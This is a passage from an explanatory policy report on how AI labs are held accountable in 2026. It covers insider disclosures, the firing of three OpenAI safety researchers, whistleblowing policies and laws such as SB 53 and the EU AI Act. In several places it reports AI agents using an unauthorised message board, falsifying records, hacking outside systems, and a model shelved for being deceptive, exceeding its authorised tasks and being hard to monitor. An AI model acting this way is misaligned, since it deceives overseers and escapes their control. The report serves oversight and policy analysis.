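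Nobody appears to have given an outside evaluator those jobs. People have hardly tried auditing AI labs, so the evidence from 2026 neither shows that it fails nor proves that it works. METR, a small organisation, did most of the work described here, with each lab's permission. The results show that a few capable people with access can correct a company's account within days or weeks, but not whether they could find something serious that a lab wanted to hide.

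## What have AI lab employees revealed, and at what cost?

OpenAI's agreement with METR kept the investigators from asking why nobody had acted on the warnings of May 2026. Some OpenAI employees presumably knew the answer, and their access to it did not depend on the agreement. Lab employees have made a good deal public since 2024, and several have lost their jobs in disputes over what they told outsiders. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI, but this is a poor reason to think better of the other labs, because their employees may just be less willing to speak out.

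### The disputes of 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said human resources had given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about protecting the company's secrets from foreign spies, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

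The next month *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. The terms also forbade departing employees to mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

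OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. But until that May, former employees were silent partly because of a contract, so their silence was weaker evidence that they had no concerns.

In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reproduced. They asked the labs to stop banning criticism, to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws protect reports of illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.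 All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was needed and said it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

Kokotajlo also said that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India before a safety board set up by the two companies had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this to the *New York Times*, then confirmed that it had run a small test without the board's prior review. This is a real case much like the skipped biology test, and an insider exposed it. But the test took place in 2022, so the public learned of it more than a year too late to influence the release.

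That July, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. Executives had told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 but had not told the public, so employees had known about it for more than a year before the newspaper's report.

Also in July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. The agreements appeared to require employees to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, although OpenAI insisted it had never tried to stop anyone from raising them. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, members of Congress asked whether OpenAI protected whistleblowers, as it required its suppliers to do. Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman about what they saw as a discrepancy between his public comments and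 reports of the company's actions.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, so the disclosures had led to some correction within about five months, at least on paper. Their effect on researchers' freedom to publish was less obvious. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

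### What a reader could check in 2026

Some disclosures in 2026 were warnings and others were facts. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). A senior colleague publicly agreed with him.

A researcher who gives up a job at a leading lab to give this warning is probably sincere, and the colleague's agreement suggests that the view is not eccentric. But a warning like this describes what people believe without identifying a skipped test or a hidden incident, so even an auditor or regulator who took it seriously would not know which records to ask for.

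Outsiders also learn very little about any particular model when many employees speak together. According to the letter the three dismissed researchers later wrote, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The number of signatures is good evidence of how widespread a concern was among the staff, and signing with many others is safer than speaking alone.

Anonymous sources gave Axios the figure of "tens of thousands" of AI security incidents that circulated in late September. The meaning of that figure depends on what counts as an incident. OpenAI had confirmed only that it had notified dozens of third parties. In November, Axios also reported anonymous accounts that staff thought some unreleased models were unsafe. Without knowing what the staff had seen, outsiders cannot tell whether "unsafe" meant that a model had failed a test or merely made someone uneasy.

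The *Wall Street Journal*'s report on GPT-6.1 Astra, also in late September, gave readers more detail. It said that OpenAI had shelved the model after planning to release it in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, according to Reuters. The *Journal* added that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Outsiders could not rerun the tests, but they knew which model had failed and that OpenAI had confirmed the result on the record. The report is also a rare example of an internal safeguard that apparently worked.

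Reuters' stories about the German wiki and the leaked user images had been specific in the same way, and OpenAI confirmed the main facts of both within a day. A company can hardly avoid answering when a reporter asks whether certain agents were its own, whereas it can respond to a general warning by saying that it takes safety seriously.

The most useful disclosures are also the most dangerous for employees to make. Thousands of people could have written that AI might kill everyone, but perhaps a dozen would know that a lab had skipped a certain model's biology test. If a newspaper reported that fact, the lab would have a short list of suspects. This may be why people tend to sign warnings but pass on facts anonymously, although readers would prefer a named source for the facts.

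A leak can also bring suspicion on people who had nothing to do with it. On 1 September, *The Information* published an article about security concerns over a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. This supported the article's general concern but not every detail. Three OpenAI safety researchers soon denied that they were the source.

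### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shortly before the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

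OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

A week later the researchers replied in a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they leaked to *The Information* or told the press about their dismissals. They point out that *The Information*'s article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor.

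Each of them gave a different account of what OpenAI had objected to. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported what Korbak and Wang said the company had told them. Balesni's version appears in Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with two other critics of the company. The replies in the last column come mainly from the researchers' letter:

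| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
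| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | His work on an agreement between companies required it. Senior people knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Korbak said he received his reason orally, not in writing, before a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The letter also mentions a rumour that someone had shared a memo meant for the board. The three say OpenAI never raised the rumour with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

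OpenAI said on 9 October that its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". But it gave no further details of what they had done, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted. When *Fortune* asked, it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

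Another *Wall Street Journal* report, published on 22 October and summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), gave more details. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Signal is an encrypted messaging service that OpenAI considered unapproved. The company said the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

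Disappearing messages would help someone pass on secrets, but many people who care about security also use them out of habit. If the messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both have lost evidence that could have shown whether there was any misconduct.

Both sides' accounts could be largely true, since OpenAI and Korbak may be describing the same conversations when OpenAI speaks of mishandled information and Korbak speaks of doing his job. Korbak and his colleagues acknowledge that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was making its policies as it went along. An employee who told METR information that managers had decided to withhold would have broken a rule that most companies would enforce, but might also have made METR's report more accurate. Nobody has publicly shown that Korbak did this.

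To settle the dispute, an outsider would need to see the rules that applied at the time, the surviving messages, and how OpenAI treated other employees who communicated in the same way. None of this is public. OpenAI's refusal to give details is weak evidence against the company, because employers rarely publish their case against former staff and may be sued if they do. The researchers have their own reasons to describe their conduct favourably.

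Koch and his co-authors are less cautious. They note that on 12 September Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea, and that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on working with outside evaluators two days before the dismissals. They conclude that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The timing is awkward for the company, but they assume that the three shared only what OpenAI had agreed to share, which the company disputes.

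None of the three says they were fired for formally reporting wrongdoing, so this is not a standard whistleblowing case. Even if OpenAI is truthful in saying that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, its employees might still decide that talking to an outside evaluator is too risky. Korbak et al., who are not neutral observers, say that their former colleagues are already afraid to speak. That fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the remaining staff do not know what those grounds were.

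The researchers asked OpenAI to say clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep its promise to embed evaluators in the company, because they feared it might use their dismissal as an excuse to give METR less access. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks.

### Why insiders stay silent or go unheard

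Money is an obvious reason to keep quiet. OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees at short notice because they have no fixed contract, and Transformer notes that they could then lose lucrative future payouts. Suppose, hypothetically, that an engineer expects $3 million in equity over the next few years and thinks reporting a problem carries a one in five chance of dismissal. The expected cost of reporting is $600,000, and the engineer gains nothing if the report succeeds. The median reward in the drug industry study by Kesselheim and colleagues was also $3 million, so a reward of that size might do little more than replace what a dismissed AI engineer would lose.

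Some employees would risk their right to stay in the US as well as money. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual US permit for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country.

AI safety is also a small profession. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI security institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. People move between the same few labs and evaluators, so an employee with a reputation for disloyalty may find it hard to get similar work anywhere. These connections can help an employee find someone trustworthy to confide in, but they also make it easier for others to guess who confided.

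Confidentiality agreements discourage people from speaking even when the law would let them, since they may not know which disclosures it protects and finding out could mean an expensive legal dispute. Meta, which also develops AI, enforced an arbitration clause that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting a book she had published about the company. When she appeared on stage in London, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

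Other employees say nothing because they don't know anything is wrong. In late May one OpenAI team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board, but the people running the hacking tests in July may not have known about it. Each group could have thought its own observation was minor.

An employee who fully understands a danger may still have no legal protection for reporting it. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that rules protecting reports of lawbreaking might not cover someone who fears a catastrophe. Rules that also cover threats to public health might protect a report about a biological weapon, but would less clearly apply to one about a model that is dangerously good at persuading people.

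Finally, the people who receive a report may not want to hear it. Transformer notes that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the complaint led to a lawsuit. The journalist who wrote the article has worked with many whistleblowers, and says nearly all of them tried an official channel without success before they came to the press. Most of the drug industry whistleblowers also complained to their managers first. The journalist's experience doesn't show that internal channels usually fail, because people whose employers fixed the problem had no reason to call a journalist.

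### What the companies promise

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked several of them about their whistleblowing policies in late 2025. The Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer. Four others gave these answers, among them xAI, Elon Musk's AI company:

| Does the policy… | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appear in public? | Yes | No | Not yet | Code of conduct public, other policies internal |
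| Cover violations of law? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cover violations of the company's safety framework? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cover misleading statements to outsiders about AI? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allow anonymous reports? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no technical protection specified | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection |
| Protect reports to outsiders? | Fully | Only to a regulator | Fully | Fully |
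| Set penalties for retaliation? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

An employee who wanted to report a skipped biology test could use the whistleblowing policy at three of the four companies, even if the lab had broken no law. xAI's policy would apply only if skipping the test was illegal. If the lab's safety report falsely implied that it had run the test, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies would cover that too, because they explicitly include discrepancies between what the company tells the public and what it does. OpenAI did not select that option.

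The answers make some of the protections look stronger than they are. OpenAI said it fully protected reports to outsiders, and the question listed journalists and civil society groups as examples. But the note OpenAI added to its answer mentions only government agencies. It would be unwise for an employee to rely on these answers when going to a newspaper without consulting a lawyer.

All four companies said that the people who handle reports could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. If this is true in practice, it would address much of Transformer's worry about the legal team. But the Future of Life Institute had to rely on what the companies told it, and nobody seems to have checked the claim against how a lab handled an actual complaint about an executive.

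Of the three companies that answered a question about deadlines for handling reports, two had set none. The third promised to acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90, and to let the employee go to a regulator if it missed those dates. Such deadlines matter when a report concerns an imminent release, although even 7 days may be too long if the launch is the next day.

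None of the four policies specified what the company would do for an employee who had suffered retaliation, such as giving the job back or paying compensation. Three companies were prepared to punish the manager responsible, but that would do little to help an engineer who had lost a visa.

Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its whistleblowing policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so, after OpenAI. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, welcomed this and said he would look for a commitment to publish how many reports employees make and how the company resolves them. OpenAI had made no such commitment. Koch also said that another AI company had sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish this kind of information.

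Such figures would be a first step towards measuring how often insiders speak up. Nobody outside a lab can currently tell whether its hotline receives a hundred reports a year or none. The numbers would need careful interpretation, because reports could increase either because a lab's conduct got worse or because its employees began to trust the hotline.

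## Do current rules rely on audits, on insiders or on publicity?

A company can rewrite its own whistleblowing policy, so employees and the public have reason to want rules that a lab cannot change. Several governments have now made such rules, most of which rely on labs to publish what they intend to do and on employees to speak up when the labs do something else.

| Rule | Audits and outside evaluation | Insiders | Publication and reporting |
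|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | None required | Protection for reports to authorities and managers, and an anonymous internal channel | Public safety framework, public report on each new model, confidential incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None required | The state's general whistleblower law | More detailed frameworks than California's, and faster incident reports |
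| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | The state's general whistleblower law | Broadly similar to California's |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Outside evaluators for most new models, and evaluation by the European Commission | Protection for staff with EU contracts, and an online reporting tool | Incident reports to the EU's AI Office |
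| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | None | Protection for reports of danger as well as lawbreaking | None |
| White House accord of September 2026, voluntary | An external auditor or evaluator | No protection among its four commitments | Reports to a committee of the company's board |

### California makes the broken promise illegal

SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This makes a lab's promises legally binding, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff. A lab that breaks them can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

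When Bommasani and colleagues advised California's governor in June 2025, a lab that ignored its own safety protocol might not have broken any law. Now a large lab breaks the law if it skips a biology test that its framework promises for every model.

The fine is tiny for a company like OpenAI, which was reportedly raising money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But the change matters a great deal to employees, because their legal protection often depends on whether their employer has broken a law.

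Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee in the state who reports lawbreaking to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 passed, called this the most important existing protection for lab staff. Its biggest gap was that it did not protect reports of dangers that broke no law. For that reason, an engineer who reported a skipped test in 2025 would probably not have been protected, but the same report should now qualify.

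Trade secret law has a similar condition. LawAI explains that it gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A lab could well argue that its test records are trade secrets. Because skipping the test is now illegal, the engineer has a much stronger claim to immunity for showing those records to the Attorney General.

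SB 53 also gives special protection to employees in California whose job is to assess or manage risk. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the lab has broken no law. But the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

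LawAI objected to a similar list in an early draft of the law. It gave the example of a model that could teach people to make conventional bombs and plan attacks with them. The draft probably would not have protected an employee who reported this, even if the lab had lied about its test results. The final law lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, but its list still omits conventional bombs.

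Both Californian laws protect employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that the lab did something wrong, without requiring them to prove it. An engineer who searched the test archive, found no biology results and reported this would probably be protected even if a colleague had filed the results somewhere else.

Large developers must also give their risk staff an anonymous internal channel. Employees need only act in good faith to use it, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. The lab must update the employee every month on its investigation and share summaries with its officers and directors, according to National Law Review. Monthly updates are more than most labs had promised, but they would not help much if a launch were a week away. SB 53 may also have widened some labs' own policies. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covered violations of law but not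 violations of its safety framework, and for a large developer in California those two kinds of violation now overlap.

If a lab retaliates, the employee can sue, and a lab that loses may have to pay the employee's legal fees. Whistleblowers who win such cases often get money or their old job back. But few lawsuits end within the 60 days that a fired engineer on an H-1B visa has to find another sponsor. SB 53 also offers no reward like the ones drug industry whistleblowers received.

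Neither California law protects an employee who talks to a journalist or an outside evaluator. SB 53 protects disclosures only to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and SB 53 would not clearly have protected those conversations. An auditor therefore depends on the lab's permission to get candid answers from its staff.

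### What the public learns in California

SB 53 requires large labs to publish, with each new model, a summary of the risk assessments done under their framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A lab that had skipped the biology test would have to leave it out, which a careful reader might notice, or lie about it. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about a lab's compliance with its framework, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. The vague statement that the lab had "assessed" biological risk is therefore more dangerous for the company than it used to be.

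Labs may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later check whether a lab had redacted anything else.

One weakness is that a lab has 30 days after making a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons. An executive in a hurry could apparently drop the biology test, release the model and explain the change weeks later. The summary published at launch would still have to omit the test, but readers would not yet know that the lab had withdrawn its promise to run it.

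The public learns much less about incidents. Labs must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. It also exempts whistleblowing reports from risk staff and the summaries that labs file, usually every three months, on the risks of using their models internally.

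From January 2027, the office will produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. The Attorney General will do the same for reports from whistleblowers. These summaries should give outsiders their first idea of how often lab employees go to the authorities.

The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Most of the incidents SB 53 defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these. The only category that might fit covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

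OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records, but lawyers could argue at length about whether this showed a materially higher risk. The case for reporting the messages on the German wiki would be even weaker. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report either of the incidents that the public heard most about in 2026.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too. The state office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review anyone else's.

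### Why Illinois will have audits and California won't

California came close to requiring audits in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened the working group that produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues. SB 53 was meant to put that report's recommendations into law. A California Legislature analysis calls SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

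Opponents had many other objections to SB 1047, so its defeat can't be attributed to audits alone. But California ended up relying on publicity and insiders instead of auditors. SB 53 requires large labs to describe their approach to using third parties to assess risk, but sets no minimum for that use.

New York made much the same choice. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires labs to report incidents within 72 hours and to include more detail in their frameworks, but Kodama and Chen describe it as otherwise quite similar to California's law. New York also already has a general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, which covers employees' reports to a supervisor or public body about lawbreaking or about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

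Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor who compares a sample of releases with the lab's framework would have a good chance of finding the skipped biology test, but one who worked as PwC did at Facebook would probably miss it. An annual audit may come too late to stop a release, though the prospect of one could deter the executive.

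Illinois also has a broad whistleblower law. LawAI reports that employees there need only believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. But most of the people who build the leading models work in California, so few of them can use the Illinois law.

### Evaluators and inspectors in Europe

The EU relies more on outside experts. Its AI Act places safety duties on companies whose models took at least 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties. Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way.

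Under the Code, qualified independent evaluators should test each new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer". The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before the release. It also suggests that they may need a version of the model with few safeguards, which outsiders can rarely get. A lab one week from launch would have to postpone to give evaluators that much time. The evaluators might then run the missing biology test themselves, though perhaps without learning that the lab had skipped it.

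The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It has the power to examine models, backed by fines of up to 3 percent of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the powers these rules grant, this one comes closest to the FDA's power to inspect a drug factory.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they go on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the Act did not apply to that model.

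Labs that signed the Code must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. They must also explain the cause and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI took weeks to disclose the breach in Australia. If the Code covers such breaches, the AI Office would hear of them much sooner, but the Australian government would still have to wait for someone to tell it.

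Employees can contact the AI Office through an online reporting tool. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has given those whose contracts fall under EU law enforceable protection against retaliation. Article 15 also protects some people who go public, for instance because the authorities failed to act in time or the danger was imminent. An engineer with a Californian contract has to rely on the Code, whose signatories promise not to retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities.

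### A bill in Congress

No single federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers, but Congress has passed laws that protect them in particular industries, such as railways and food. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add one for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025 with colleagues from both parties.

The bill would protect employees across the US who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids what the lab is doing. Bullock and Arnold regard this as its most important feature (*Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). The bill would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model's weights. No contract could take these rights away, so agreements like the ones OpenAI once gave departing staff could not prevent such reports. The bill would probably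 not protect people who go to the press or who report highly speculative fears.

In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, but warned that passing any federal law is difficult. Kodama and Chen's January 2026 list of lab employees' legal protections did not include the bill.

The bill has broad support partly because it would require little of labs. They could not punish whistleblowers, but they would not have to test, publish or record anything. The bill would also protect whistleblowers without offering them rewards. By contrast, Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to some 444 whistleblowers since 2012, or about $5 million each.

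### Four promises at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies promised four layers of controls, summarised by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls will monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
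2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord sets out the most complete system of audits in any of these rules, and it applies sooner than Illinois's, but it is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that governments might later turn its measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

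The board committee could prove the most useful part. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard such warnings directly could overrule the executives, though it could also say nothing, as Ranbaxy's directors did.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed, with SpaceX now representing Elon Musk's AI business:

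| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The companies have agreed to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the controls the auditors will check, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the commitments requires a company to publish the findings.

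The scope of the audits is unclear too. Under the September text, the outsider would assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). PwC assessed much the same thing when it tested the 61 controls that Facebook had listed. An auditor with that task at OpenAI could have confirmed that the automated monitors worked without asking why nobody was running them on the hacking tests.

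In December the White House said the auditor's job was to "monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which sounds like continuous work on the models themselves. A company could satisfy one description without satisfying the other.

The accord also does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two labs could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A lab might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest and independent checks on their work. Another professional auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both work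 for firms that could profit from such rules, but the cheap and often false audits in Gujarat suggest their concern is reasonable.

In October the administration's task force also told labs to report incidents directly and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### Who would find the skipped test?

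Suppose a large Californian lab skips its promised biology test in December 2026 and releases the model in the US and Europe. No American law requires anyone outside the company to look for the missing test. The accord's auditor may have only just signed a contract. Under the EU's Code, an outside evaluator should have examined the model itself, and the Commission could demand more information if it had reason to be suspicious.

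The dozen employees who know about the skipped test are in a much better position to report it than they would have been two years earlier. Any of them in California has legal protection when reporting it to the Attorney General or a supervisor, and the risk staff can use the anonymous channel. Their reports would be exempt from public records requests. Customers would see only the lab's published summary, in which the lab would have either left out the biology test or lied about it. Unless a reader noticed the gap or the Attorney General took the lab to court, the public would probably hear about the skipped test only if an employee gave up legal protection and called a journalist.

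## Can audits, insiders and publicity be made to strengthen one another?

A journalist who hears that a lab skipped a test cannot demand the test records, and an auditor who can demand them may never think to ask. Most proposals for combining audits, whistleblowing and publicity are meant to get what an employee knows to someone with an auditor's access, and then to make the result public enough that the lab has to respond.

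A tip tells auditors where to look, as Thakur's did for the FDA's inspectors at Ranbaxy. A written standard, in turn, helps insiders make claims that can be checked. An employee who might otherwise say only that "the biology testing felt rushed" can say "our framework requires this test and there is no result on file," which an outsider with access could check in an afternoon. Publicity makes both the tip and the standard harder to ignore. OpenAI began its long search of its records only after the break-in at Hugging Face, although its staff had already seen agents breaking the rules.

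The channels can also interfere with one another. For example, an employee who contradicts a clean audit report may find it harder to be heard than if nobody had audited the lab.

### What auditors do with a tip

US auditing standards require financial auditors to consider whistleblowers' tips when deciding where a company's accounts might be wrong. In *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, Kuang, Lee and Qin (2021) tested whether this makes any difference. They collected allegations of financial wrongdoing reported to the US government between 2004 and 2014, and compared the accused companies with others weighted to resemble them.

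Auditors charged the accused companies more, whether or not the allegation held up. A later paper, *Whistleblowing Allegations and Payout Policy*, puts the increase at 9.3 percent. But auditors were more likely to fault a company's internal controls only when the allegation had substance. They seem to have taken every allegation seriously and then worked out which ones had merit.

There are other possible explanations. Auditors may charge more partly to cover the risk of a lawsuit. The study also treated an allegation as having substance if the whistleblower won the case, and a critical audit opinion may itself have helped some whistleblowers win. Still, when auditors put in more effort in the year of the allegation, the company was less likely to have to correct that year's accounts later, which suggests that some of the extra work was useful.

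Kuang and colleagues also interviewed seven auditors. One partner said the firm checked clients' logs of internal complaints every three or six months. But the auditors generally did not investigate a complaint deeply while the company was still handling it, partly because they expected the company to filter what it told them. The fee data also suggest that auditors knew of a possible problem and left it to the company. Audit fees were already higher in the year before an allegation reached the government, but auditors were no more likely to fault the company's controls that year.

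At an AI lab, that habit could be harmful. If an auditor reads the hotline log in January, sees a complaint about a missing biology test and waits for the lab to finish its own inquiry, the lab may release the model before the inquiry ends.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has combined inspections with tips from workers for decades. At least two resident inspectors are based at each plant. According to the NRC, they visit the control room, watch the operators work and read their logbooks. The government tried the idea at a few sites from 1974, and had 20 such inspectors in 1978. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the government expanded the programme quickly after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and that every operating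 plant had resident inspectors by 1981.

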